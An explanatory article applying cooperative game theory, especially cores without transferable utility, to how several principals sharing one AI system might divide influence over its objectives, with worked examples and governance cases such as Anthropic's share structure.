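# Non-Transferable Utility Cores for Dividing Influence over an AI's Objectives

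## Principals, coalitions and a shared AI

The core is a concept from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share the result. An arrangement among all the players is in the core if no group of them could make all its members better off by acting on its own. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881, and credits Donald Gillies with rediscovering it for game theory in 1959.

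Economists mostly use the core to study trade, but it also applies when several people, firms or states share an AI system and must agree on its objectives. Suppose a hospital, a chain of clinics and a drug company jointly own one. The hospital and the clinics want it to work on diagnosis, and the drug company wants it to design drugs. They have to find objectives that all three will accept, or split up.

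### Serving several people with one model

Developers of language models already face a version of this problem. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use those judgments to fit a reward model, which scores answers, then train the language model to give answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens when the people disagree. Giving each answer a single score then amounts to a collective decision about whose view prevails, even if the developers never chose a rule for making it.

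In an idealised case, developers know exactly what share of people prefers each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can score every answer independently. The standard method then ranks answers by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that ranks an answer higher the more likely a randomly drawn person is to prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Real reward models instead compute all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues prove that a simple linear reward model of this kind can learn to score one answer above another even when every person prefers the second. Later work extended the result to richer models. The proof constructs such cases, so it does not establish how often they occur in practice.

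In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 already trained models as assistants to several users at once, for example a chief executive who wants a project halted and an engineer who wants it continued. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. Some newer models lost less accuracy. GLM-5.3, which had the best average score across the tests, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

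Yang and colleagues formally describe the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities (numbers for how well each user does), with the weights supplied from outside. In the test of clashing instructions, a fixed ranking of authority sets the weights, so a model only has to comply with it. The hospital, the clinics and the drug company have no such ranking, so they have to settle the weights themselves, and any of them may leave the talks.

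### Policies and payoffs

Most of the vocabulary for this situation comes from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). A *principal* is a party whose wishes the shared AI should serve; the paper's examples are individuals, companies and states. A *policy* specifies the probability of each next action for every possible history of what the AI has observed and done. It therefore covers how the AI divides its effort between diagnosis and drug design, and how it would respond to news.

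When principals hold different beliefs, how the AI responds to new information can matter a good deal. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which contains a bet on the cake's color.

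A principal's payoff from a policy is the average value to that principal of the policy's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the principal thinks each one is. A *payoff vector* lists the payoffs of all the principals in order. Suppose diagnosis work is worth 10 to the hospital, 10 to the clinics and nothing to the drug company, while drug design is worth 15 to the company and nothing to the other two. A policy of pure diagnosis then gives the payoff vector (10, 10, 0), and a policy of pure drug design gives (0, 0, 15).

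Principals can also choose a *lottery*, which is either a random choice among policies or a division of the AI's time among them. Its value to each principal is the average of the values of its parts, so an even lottery between the two policies gives (5, 5, 7.5). Critch and Russell assume that the AI picks one policy at random at the start and follows it from then on. Dividing the AI's time produces the same numbers only if half the time yields half the benefit, which is a reasonable assumption for some tasks but not others.

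A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off. This is a weak test, since pure diagnosis, pure drug design and every lottery between them all pass it in the hospital example. The economist John Harsanyi proved that when principals share the same beliefs, every Pareto-efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell later proved that when beliefs differ, the weights must shift over time toward the principal whose predictions better fit what the AI observes. Neither theorem determines the starting weights.

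### Blocking and the core

The core narrows the choice based on what groups of principals could achieve on their own. A *coalition* is any group of principals, including a group of one, and the *grand coalition* is all of them. A coalition *blocks* an arrangement if it can, acting alone, make every member strictly better off.

The simplest version of the theory assumes *transferable utility*, or TU. Members of a coalition can pay one another, and in Serrano's words money moves payoff "at a one-to-one rate" from any player to any other. If a principal gets a benefit worth 10 and pays 3 to another principal, the first ends up with 7 and the second gains 3. A single number, v(S), then describes each coalition S. It is the largest total payoff that the members can secure, and they can split it in any way they like.

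Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, work through a three-player game that suits the three owners. Any two of the three can outvote the third and set the policy. Suppose for the moment that the drug-design work turns out to be useless, so that only diagnosis benefits anyone. The totals are:

| Coalition | Total it can secure |
|---|---|
| All three | 20 |
| Hospital and clinics | 20 |
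| Hospital and drug company | 10 |
| Clinics and drug company | 10 |
| Any owner alone | 0 |

A division of the 20 lies in the TU core if every coalition S receives at least its own total, v(S). If a coalition receives less than v(S), its members can take v(S) instead and divide it so that each of them gains. If it receives v(S) or more, no split of v(S) can make all of them better off.

If the AI works on diagnosis and nobody pays anybody, the division is (10, 10, 0). The hospital and the clinics together get 20, which is their total. The hospital and the company together get 10, and so do the clinics and the company. Nobody gets less than 0. No coalition can block this division, so it is in the core.

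Under (14, 6, 0), the clinics pay the hospital 4. The clinics and the drug company together receive 6, but they could secure 10 by outvoting the hospital, keeping the AI on diagnosis and cancelling the payment. The clinics would then hold 10 and could give the company 2 for its vote, keeping 8 for themselves. Both would do better than under (14, 6, 0), so they block it.

In this game, (10, 10, 0) is the only division in the core. The hospital and the clinics must get 20 between them, which leaves nothing for the company, and each must get 10 to keep it from pairing up with the company. Serrano treats the core as a prediction of where players settle when they can freely form groups, not as a standard of fairness, so the company's zero can be in the core even though it may look harsh. He contrasts the core with the Shapley value, which gives each player a share based on its average contribution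 and which he reads as an answer to how the gains should be divided.

### Why influence over an AI is not like money

Suppose now that drug design works and is worth 15 to the company. As a favour to the company, the hospital uses its influence to have the AI spend a tenth of its time on drugs. The hospital's payoff drops from 10 to 9 and the company gains 1.5. The clinics also drop from 10 to 9, although they offered nothing. Had the hospital paid the company in cash, the clinics would have lost nothing. Influence works differently because a single policy applies to everybody, which makes the AI's behaviour what economists call a public good. No lottery over these two policies can move satisfaction between the hospital and the clinics, since their payoffs always rise and fall together.

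Even between two principals, what one gives up need not equal what the other receives. Suppose Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half of it. If Alice has the whole cake and gives Bob half, she loses 10 and he gains 20. If she then gives him the other half, she loses 20 and he gains 10. The sum of their payoffs goes from 30 to 40 and back to 30. They cannot split the 40 however they like. Payoffs of (35, 5), for example, are impossible because no division of the cake gives either of them more than 30. Measuring Alice's utility in different units does not help, because the ratio of her loss to Bob's gain changes as she gives him more cake.

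Money could still make utility transferable if all the principals valued it alike. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Coalitional Game Theory*, teach that TU holds whenever payoffs come in a "universal currency". More exactly, Kaneko and Wooders require that each player's utility equal the value of the outcome plus the money received, U(x, m) = u(x) + m, so that the sum a player would pay to move from one policy to another does not depend on the player's wealth. A government, a small charity and a private citizen who share an AI are unlikely to meet that condition, and some principals may refuse to put a price on certain objectives.

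Kaneko and Wooders also separate this condition, which concerns what the players want, from whether the rules let them pay one another. Either can fail while the other holds. Two firms, for example, might value money identically and still have no legal way to buy each other's votes on a joint board.

### When side payments exist

Parties with a stake in the same AI do sometimes pay each other. Microsoft took in about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, according to the French news report *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026), and OpenAI is to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. Parties can also make concessions instead of paying cash. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's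 models in a revised deal. These bargains concern access and revenue, but parties who can strike them could presumably also trade money or computing power for a say in a model's objectives.

Advertising comes closer to a direct sale of influence. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) describes an auction in which a language model writes its answer in segments, advertisers bid at each segment, and the bids change the probabilities of what the model writes next. *LLM-Auction* (2025) brings the bids in earlier, by fine-tuning the model so that its answers shift toward a target that takes the bids into account. Advertisers in either system can buy influence, though this does not make influence itself a currency. The reader still gets the altered text, which is why the first design includes a penalty for straying too far from what is relevant.

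How well TU approximates a bargain depends mostly on the size of the payments. Kaneko and Wooders defend it when payments are small relative to the players' incomes, since a small payment hardly changes how much the next dollar is worth. It might well fit a few firms negotiating over a minor feature of a shared model. The quarterly sum from OpenAI came to nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, which is already large for this approximation, and a dispute over the main objectives of a powerful AI could involve stakes that no party could cover in cash.

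Assuming transferable utility where it does not hold can also reverse the answer. Suppose the same three owners decide by majority, and drug design is worth 15 to the company. If payments are possible, the hospital and the clinics can still secure 20 together, and each of them can now secure 15 with the company. A division in the core would have to give the three pairs at least 20 + 15 + 15 = 50 in all. Each owner belongs to two pairs, so the three owners would need at least 25 between them. Only 20 is available, so the core is empty. Starting from (10, 10, 0), the company can offer the hospital 12 for its vote and keep 3. The clinics can then offer the hospital 13 and keep 7, the company can offer the clinics 8, and the bidding can continue indefinitely.

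If the rules forbid payments, the company has nothing to offer. The hospital and the clinics choose diagnosis, neither can do better in any other coalition, and (10, 10, 0) is stable. A single total for each coalition cannot describe this situation, because the hospital and the clinics can have 10 each but cannot turn that into 14 and 6. The theory therefore needs the whole set of payoff vectors that each coalition can secure.

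## The core when utility cannot be transferred

In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (1960), Aumann and Peleg replaced each coalition's single total with a set of payoff vectors. Aumann then used such sets to define the core in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961). Gillies's earlier definition had covered only games in which players could pay one another. Economists now call the broader class non-transferable utility, or NTU, games.

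### Feasible sets

The feasible set V(S) contains every payoff vector that the members of coalition S can secure for themselves. Each vector has one entry per member of S.

When the hospital, the clinics and the drug company vote without payments, the hospital and the clinics can secure (10, 10). The hospital and the drug company can secure (10, 0), (0, 15) or a lottery between the two, such as (5, 7.5). Their feasible set therefore has a sloping edge, along which the company gains 1.5 for every 1 the hospital gives up.

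Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, give the usual conditions on V(S):

- V(S) is closed, which means that it includes its own edge. If the members can get as near as they like to (10, 10), they can get (10, 10).
- V(S) allows waste. If (10, 10) is feasible then so is (10, 4), because a principal can always throw payoff away.
- V(S) is bounded where it matters. Waste lets payoffs fall without limit, so the whole set cannot be bounded. The condition covers only the vectors that give each member at least what that member could get alone, and it rules out unlimited gains.

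Aumann's original list had two more conditions. The first is that V(S) is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its vectors. Principals who can use lotteries meet this condition automatically, but principals who must settle on a single policy may not. The second is that two groups with no members in common can achieve together whatever they can achieve apart. This is reasonable for a shared AI if the principals may agree to run two systems side by side. It could fail if, for example, competition law stopped all of them from acting jointly but let smaller groups do so.

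### From feasible sets to the core

Aumann gave two ways to determine what a coalition can achieve when outsiders may work against it. Either way gives each coalition S a feasible set V(S) of payoff vectors, and these sets are all we need to define the core. A payoff vector x is in the core if it belongs to V(N), where N is the grand coalition, and no coalition S has a vector y in V(S) with yᵢ > xᵢ for every member i.

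The same definition has a geometric form. Let U(S) be the set of payoff vectors for all the principals whose entries for the members of S lie in V(S), whatever the entries for everyone else. Then

core = V(N) ∖ ⋃ int U(S)

where the union runs over all coalitions and "int" stands for the interior, the set without its edge. A vector lies in the interior of U(S) exactly when S has room to raise all its members at once. The definition therefore starts with everything the principals can have together and cuts away what each coalition would block. If nothing remains, the core is empty.

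The union includes the grand coalition, so an arrangement also fails if all the principals could improve on it together. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2025) give an example in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, which studies public goods made from pooled resources, a setting close to a shared AI. Two players each contribute one unit of a resource. Each has a favourite good that is worth 1 per unit to that player and nothing to the other, and a third good is worth 2/3 per unit to both. If they merge their favourite plans, one unit goes to each favourite and each player gets 1. If they put both units into the third good, each gets 4/3. Dividing an AI's time between what each principal would have chosen alone can fail in the same way.

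A game with transferable utility (TU) is the special case in which every feasible set is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For a pair, this is the set of payoffs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ v({1, 2}). Its boundary is a straight line along which one member loses exactly what the other gains. Removing the interior, where the payoffs sum to strictly less than v({1, 2}), leaves the payoffs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ v({1, 2}), which is the TU core's condition for that pair.

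Aumann also asked whether the core changes if some arrangements are excluded before the rest are compared, either those that leave a principal worse off than acting alone or those that everyone could improve on. He proved that it stays the same in both cases if the possible outcomes are lotteries over a finite list. His proof requires outcome sets with flat faces, and he gave a counterexample in which the set has a curved edge.

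### When payments break up a stable arrangement

In Example A, principals 1, 2 and 3 share an AI that gives each of them a utility of 3. Any two can leave and build a smaller system, but it will serve only one of them well.

| Coalition | What its members can secure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 each | 9 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 for principal 1, 0 for principal 2 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 for principal 2, 0 for principal 3 | 7 |
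| 3 and 1 | 7 for principal 3, 0 for principal 1 | 7 |
| Anyone alone | 0 | 0 |

The cycle is artificial, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If the principals can pay one another, principal 1 can leave with principal 2 and hand over 3.5, so that each has 3.5 instead of 3. As in the owners' voting game with payments, each pair needs at least 7, which makes 21 across the three pairs. Each principal belongs to two pairs, so the three principals would need at least 10.5 between them. They have only 9 to divide, so some pair can always gain by leaving, and the core is empty.

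Without payments, principal 2 has no reason to leave with principal 1, because principal 2's utility would fall from 3 to 0. Principal 3 would lose just as much by leaving with principal 2, and principal 1 by leaving with principal 3. A principal who leaves alone also gets 0. No coalition can make all its members better off, so (3, 3, 3) is in the core.

### When payments hold an arrangement together

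Example B keeps the cycle but changes the numbers. Any two principals who leave can get 2 for the first and 1 for the second. All three together can adopt any pair's policy, which leaves the third principal with 0. Their only other option is a policy worth 9 to principal 1 and 0 to the others. A principal alone gets 0.

If the principals can pay each other, they can adopt the policy worth 9 and have principal 1 pay 3 to each of the others. Every pair then has 6 and could secure only 3 by leaving, so (3, 3, 3) is in the core.

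Now remove payments and lotteries, so that the principals must pick one of the four policies. Each of them fails:

| Policy | Payoffs | Pair that blocks it | What the pair gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by 1 and 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 and 3 | 2 goes from 1 to 2, and 3 from 0 to 1 |
| Chosen by 2 and 3 | (0, 2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 3 goes from 1 to 2, and 1 from 0 to 1 |
| Chosen by 3 and 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 1 and 2 | 1 goes from 1 to 2, and 2 from 0 to 1 |
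| Best for 1 | (9, 0, 0) | 2 and 3 | 2 goes from 0 to 2, and 3 from 0 to 1 |

Discarding some payoff would only make these blocks easier, so the core is empty. Principal 1 would give up some of the 9 to keep the others from leaving, but cannot transfer any of it.

Lotteries fix the problem, for reasons that Herbert Scarf's 1967 theorem on balanced games makes general. Give (9, 0, 0) a weight of 0.1, (0, 2, 1) a weight of 0.7 and (1, 0, 2) a weight of 0.2. The payoffs are:

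- principal 1: 0.1 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.1
- principal 2: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4
- principal 3: 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1

No pair blocks, because at least one member of each pair would lose by leaving. If principals 1 and 2 left, principal 2 would fall from 1.4 to 1. If 2 and 3 left, principal 3 would fall from 1.1 to 1, and if 3 and 1 left, principal 1 would fall from 1.1 to 1.

We still have to check that the three principals cannot all do better together. We can score each policy by adding principal 1's payoff, 2.5 times principal 2's and 4 times principal 3's. The three policies in the lottery each score 9 and (2, 1, 0) scores 4.5, so no lottery over the four can score more than 9. The lottery's payoffs, (1.1, 1.4, 1.1), also score 9, so a lottery that gave every principal more would have to score above 9, which is impossible. The lottery is therefore in the core.

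The result depends on when the principals can leave. If the lottery is a random draw and they can leave afterwards, it does not help, because some pair would block whichever policy was drawn. The principals have to commit before the draw. Alternatively, the AI can divide its time among the three policies and interleave the work, so that nobody collects a full share early and then leaves.

Non-transferability can therefore help or harm stability. Allowing payments enlarges every coalition's feasible set, which gives the grand coalition more arrangements that might be stable but also gives smaller coalitions more objections. In Example A, the three principals already split their 9 evenly, so payments mostly helped the pairs. In Example B, the pairs had only 3 to share, and payments mattered mainly because they let principal 1 share the 9.

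*A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form* (Bhattacharya, 2022) lists a related property of the core, called antimonotonicity. If the feasible sets of smaller coalitions shrink while the grand coalition's stays the same, every arrangement in the core remains there, and others may join it. Banning payments only within breakaway groups therefore cannot destroy a stable arrangement, though banning them for everyone can, as Example B shows.

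Lotteries cannot always replace payments. In another example from Martínez Mori and Toriello, three players each contribute one unit of a resource, and they can split the pooled units between two public goods in any proportion. Each unit of the first good is worth 2/3 to players 1 and 2 and −2/3 to player 3. Each unit of the second is worth 1/3 to everyone. Players 1 and 2 can leave, put their two units into the first good and get 4/3 each. To stop them, the joint plan must give at least one of them 4/3, which leaves player 3 with at most 0. Player 3 can get 1/3 alone by putting one unit into the second good, so the core is empty.

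If the players could pay each other, this case would have an outcome in the core. All three could fund the second good, which is worth 1 to each of them, and player 3 could pay 1/3 to each of the others. The payoffs would be (4/3, 4/3, 1/3), which no coalition can beat. The example assumes that player 3 escapes the disliked good by leaving, but a principal who leaves a shared AI might still be affected by what it does.

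### Costly and limited payments

Real payments often make utility only partly transferable. Bludov and Musin describe two people who work together, where only one can receive the money and a bank charges a fee to pass it on. The feasible set is then no longer a half-space, because the giver loses more than the recipient gains. The same kind of loss occurs when a principal gives computing time as compensation and that time is worth less to the recipient than to the principal.

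In Example A, (3, 3, 3) is stable if a quarter or more of each payment is lost. Principal 1 gets 7 by leaving with principal 2 and must keep more than 3 to gain from it, so it can pay principal 2 less than 4. Principal 2 must receive more than 3, so both can gain only if more than three quarters of the payment arrives. With a 20% loss, principal 1 can pay 3.9 and keep 3.1 while principal 2 receives 3.12, so the pair blocks (3, 3, 3). At that loss the core is empty, because an arrangement that no pair blocks would need a total of at least 9.33.

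Example B tolerates much larger losses. Even if half of every payment vanished, the principals could adopt the policy worth 9 to principal 1, who would pay 4 to each of the others, each of whom would receive 2. The payoffs would be (1, 2, 2), so every pair would hold at least 3, the most any pair can secure by leaving.

Payments may also be possible within some groups but not others. Kovalenkov and Wooders (2001), in *Epsilon Cores of Games with Limited Side Payments*, point out that large transfers may need the agreement of many people, which can be hard to get. In their example, any two players can earn £2 together. With 101 players and unrestricted transfers, one player could collect all £100 that the fifty pairs earn. If transfers can take place only within groups of at most 11, nobody can receive more than £10.

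The effect on stability depends on which groups can make payments. Suppose any two principals in Example A could pay each other after leaving, but the three could not do so while sharing the AI. The core would still be empty, because each pair could divide its 7, while all three together could still have at most 9.

### Indifferent members and small gains

Under the definition used so far, often called *strict* blocking, a coalition blocks only if all its members gain. Under *weak* blocking, it blocks if at least one member gains and none loses. The two definitions are equivalent when utility is transferable, because a member who gains can share some of that gain with the others so that everyone is better off.

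Weak and strict blocking can differ when utility is not transferable. For example, the hospital and the clinics can get (10, 10), or (10, 4) if the clinics throw away 6. Moving from (10, 4) to (10, 10) helps the clinics and leaves the hospital unchanged, so the pair blocks (10, 4) weakly but not strictly. If the clinics could pay the hospital part of the gain, both would be better off.

Many authors avoid the issue by assuming that feasible sets are *non-levelled*, which excludes flat edges of this kind. Serrano lists this among the common technical assumptions. Bhattacharya objects that it means "some transferability of pay-off is implicitly smuggled in" to a theory meant to do without it. The objection is strong for a shared AI, because two principals with similar aims, such as the hospital and the clinics, have a feasible set with the kind of corner that the assumption rules out.

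Weak blocking removes some arrangements that look unreasonable. In Example A, strict blocking allows (3, 3, 2) because principals 1 and 2 would not gain from raising principal 3's utility to 3, even though doing so would leave no one worse off. Weak blocking rules out (3, 3, 2) but keeps (3, 3, 3), because if any pair left, one of its members would be worse off.

But weak blocking can also leave the core empty. In Example B without the policy worth 9, an equal lottery over the three remaining policies gives (1, 1, 1). Principals 1 and 2 could leave and get 2 and 1. Principal 2 would gain nothing, so the lottery is stable under strict blocking. Under weak blocking that pair leaves, and every other lottery is blocked too, because resisting all three pairs would take a total payoff of more than 3 and every policy has a total of 3. The equal lottery's stability therefore depends on whether an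 indifferent principal would join another in leaving.

One can also make blocking harder. Kovalenkov and Wooders use the *epsilon-core*, in which a coalition blocks only if each member gains at least a fixed amount ε. Martínez Mori and Toriello suggest a similar change to represent the difficulty or penalty of leaving the grand coalition. In Example A with free payments, a pair that leaves (3, 3, 3) has 7 to share instead of 6, so its members cannot both gain more than 0.5. Any ε above 0.5 therefore makes (3, 3, 3) stable again. For principals sharing an AI, the cost of moving data and retraining staff might easily be large enough.

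Limits on payments also affect how equally the principals fare. Kovalenkov and Wooders imagine n identical men and n identical women, where any couple has 1 to share and single people get 0. If payments can pass only between spouses, the payoffs of any two people of the same sex must be within 2ε of each other in the epsilon-core. Otherwise the worse-off person could pair up with the better-off person's spouse, and both would gain at least ε. If payments can also pass between couples, one person can receive 2nε more than others of the same sex, because everyone else can give up a small amount and still not gain enough from leaving to do so.

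## What a coalition could do on its own

Whether an arrangement is in the core depends on the feasible sets V(S), and the examples so far have simply stated what those are. For a real shared AI, someone has to work them out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points to the same gap in work on learning agents that bargain. A designer has to specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, and usually leaves it implicit. The core needs such a figure for every group as well as every individual, and there are at least three ways to arrive at one:

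- A coalition's *fallback* is what it could build or buy if it left, given its computing power, staff, data and legal position.
- Its *entitlement* is a share of the AI that it has a right to, usually in proportion to its size. This can be a share of the AI's time or a share of the probability in a lottery over policies.
- Its *decision power* is what it can impose under a voting rule. A coalition with enough votes sets the whole policy, and a coalition without them sets nothing.

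Suppose a bank, an airline and a charity supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the resources behind a shared AI. Each cares only about its own projects, and its payoff is the percentage of the AI's time spent on them. Assume that a system's usefulness is proportional to the square of the resources behind it, so a coalition with half the resources could build a system a quarter as useful. Assume also that entitlements are proportional to resources, and that any coalition with more than half the resources can set the policy. The table gives the total payoff that each coalition can divide among its members.

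| Coalition | Fallback | Entitlement | Decision power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Airline | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| Charity | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Bank and airline | 64 | 80 | 100 |
| Bank and charity | 49 | 70 | 100 |
| Airline and charity | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If V(S) is what the members of S could get by leaving, many arrangements are stable, because leaving would make everyone so much worse off that few proposals would lead to it. The core includes (75, 15, 10), since the airline and the charity could get only 25 between them by leaving, which is what they already have. It also includes (25, 45, 30) and an equal three-way split.

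If V(S) means entitlements, only (50, 30, 20) is stable. Each principal can claim its own share without any allies, and the three shares use up all of the AI's time.

If V(S) means decision power, only (100, 0, 0) is stable. Starting from (50, 30, 20), the bank and the charity can outvote the airline and split its 30 equally. A similar move is available whenever the airline or the charity has any influence. Once the bank has everything, it has no reason to join a new coalition, and the other two can't outvote it because they hold exactly half the votes. If the bank had only 49% of the votes, any two principals would have a majority and the core would be empty, as it often is under majority voting.

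In this example the AI's time can be divided like money, so one total per coalition is enough for the table. One total is no longer enough when some work benefits several principals at once. Suppose the AI can also do security research, which is worth 60 to each principal if it takes up all the AI's time. All three prefer (60, 60, 60) to (50, 30, 20), and (60, 60, 60) is stable under all three meanings of V(S). For instance, the bank and the airline could use their 80% entitlement to get 48 each from security research, and neither could get more than that unless the other got less.

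Under majority voting, the stable arrangements are now the mixtures of security research and the bank's own projects, from (60, 60, 60) to (100, 0, 0). The bank needs an ally to change the policy, and any move along this range that helps the bank hurts both possible allies. If the bank had 50.1% of the votes, it would need no ally, and only (100, 0, 0) would be stable.

### What a coalition could build or buy

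Research on federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data, shows how strongly fallbacks affect stability. In *Model-sharing Games* (2020), players who each have n data points choose whom to train with, and each wants a model with low error on its own population. The only core-stable outcome is for everyone to train together when n is fairly small, and for everyone to train alone when n is large. Every grouping is stable at a single value of n in between.

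A player with little data gets a noisy model alone, so other players' data help even if they describe a slightly different population. As the player's own data grow, there is less noise to remove, and the other players' data mostly pull the model away from what fits that player's population. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) extends the analysis to players with different amounts of data. The grand coalition is core-stable as long as no player has more than μₑ/σ² data points, where μₑ measures the noise in the data and σ² measures how much the players' populations differ. If μₑ is 100 and σ² is 4, the limit is 25 data points. Growing datasets can therefore make the coalition unstable even if the differences between the players' populations stay the same.

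The founding of Anthropic is a real case of a group acting on its fallback. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the group did not feel OpenAI's leadership was taking the safe development of powerful AI seriously, and "decided to go off and do this on our own". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he denied that they left over commercialisation or OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and called it "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision. This is one side's account, but if it is right, the group blocked the arrangement at OpenAI because they expected a lab of their own to serve their aims better.

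The case also shows how hard it is to say what a group can do "alone". The people who left had skills and ideas, but they needed other people's money to train competitive models. Fortune (2023) reported that Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. A sensible estimate of V(S) for a group of researchers therefore has to account for the money investors would give them. A contract that barred them from competing could shrink V(S) to almost nothing.

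A coalition's fallback also changes over time. Amodei recalled studying the effects of scale when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A group that left a leading lab now would probably find it much harder to match the lab it left, although investors might offer it far more than they offered in 2021.

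Another reason Amodei gave for leaving is that a successful rival can change how the original organisation behaves. If so, what the leavers get depends partly on how those who stay respond, and a fixed set V(S) leaves that response out.

### What a coalition has a right to

Entitlements are common in the theory of committee voting. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) calls a committee core-stable if no group of voters would all prefer an alternative that uses no more than their proportional share of the seats. Two thirds of the voters, for example, are entitled to two seats out of three. The paper compares this to fair taxation, where every voter contributes equally to a common budget and no group should be better off taking its contribution back and spending it separately. For a shared AI, the budget would be the AI's time.

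A coalition could instead be entitled to a probability of imposing its favourite policy. Suppose a fifth of the principals could do so with probability 1/5 and would get nothing otherwise. They would object to the shared policy only if each of them valued their favourite more than five times as much. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) adopts a similar standard for jointly trained models, in which a coalition blocks only if every member would gain significantly, relative to the coalition's size, from training its own model.

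Either way, someone has to choose how to measure size. The bank is entitled to 50 if size means resources, but if each principal counts equally, the only stable arrangement in the example without security research is an equal split. The choice may be obvious for people with equal votes, but companies and states that share an AI could reasonably argue for measuring size by money, population or need, and each would presumably favour the measure that suited it.

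### What a coalition can decide

Anthropic's filing to go public, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows how far decision power can diverge from ownership. A single Class F share, to be held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, will carry 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board through its own special share. Ordinary investors will get Class A shares with one vote each, but *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

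On general matters, the founders' company needs no allies, like the bank with 50.1%. Lichtenberg puts each founder's stake at about 240 million shares and equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of Anthropic, so the seven together own roughly a tenth. An entitlement based on ownership would give them about a tenth of the influence. The founders need a majority among themselves to decide how the special share votes. Without one, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

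Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which generally have no votes. Google also trains leading models of its own, so it has a strong fallback even though its decision power in Anthropic is close to zero.

Winning a shareholder vote does not by itself set an AI's policy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the steps in between. The trust and the founders' company elect the directors, the board supervises the executives, and executives and staff decide how to train and deploy Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its control of the board is not absolute either, since Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A model in which the majority picks the policy is therefore a rough approximation for a company like this, and would fit better if shareholders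 voted directly on the AI's objectives.

### Stability and fairness

A core built on fallbacks seems to favour stronger parties. In the example, it guarantees the bank 25 and the charity 4, and the gap could easily be wider. If the bank and the airline could build an equally good system without the charity, every stable arrangement would give the charity nothing, however much it needed the AI.

A principal can also strengthen its position in advance. Suppose the bank secretly builds its own data centre, raising its fallback from 25 to 60. Any stable arrangement must now give the bank at least 60, even if the data centre never runs. Principals who expect to bargain this way have a reason to spend money on private systems that nobody needs, just so they can threaten to leave.

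One reply is that stability is a constraint, not a theory of justice. This fits Serrano's view of the core as a prediction, since predicting that the bank will leave a bad deal does not mean approving of its demands. The principals can use the core to find which arrangements would last, then choose the fairest. This works well with the original fallbacks, because an equal split is stable. But a strong enough fallback leaves little to choose from. Once the bank can get 60 alone, the airline and the charity have at most 40 to share, whatever principle of fairness the three adopt.

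A second reply is to build fairness into the baseline by using entitlements. The bank's share is then 50 with or without its data centre, and a weak principal has a claim that does not depend on what it could do by leaving.

An entitlement does not bind a party that can leave. If the bank can get 60 on its own, it gains 10 by walking away from (50, 30, 20), and telling it that it has a right to only 50 gives it no reason to stay. Leaving would have to carry a penalty worth at least 10 to remove that gain, and a contract could impose one. Firms can ask a court to enforce such a contract, but states that share an AI may have no court that all of them obey.

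How much enforcement an entitlement needs therefore depends on the fallbacks. With the original fallbacks it needs none, because (50, 30, 20) is also in the fallback core. The practical course is to check a proposed division against both the entitlements and the fallbacks, and to look for ways to make leaving less attractive where a principal could do better alone.

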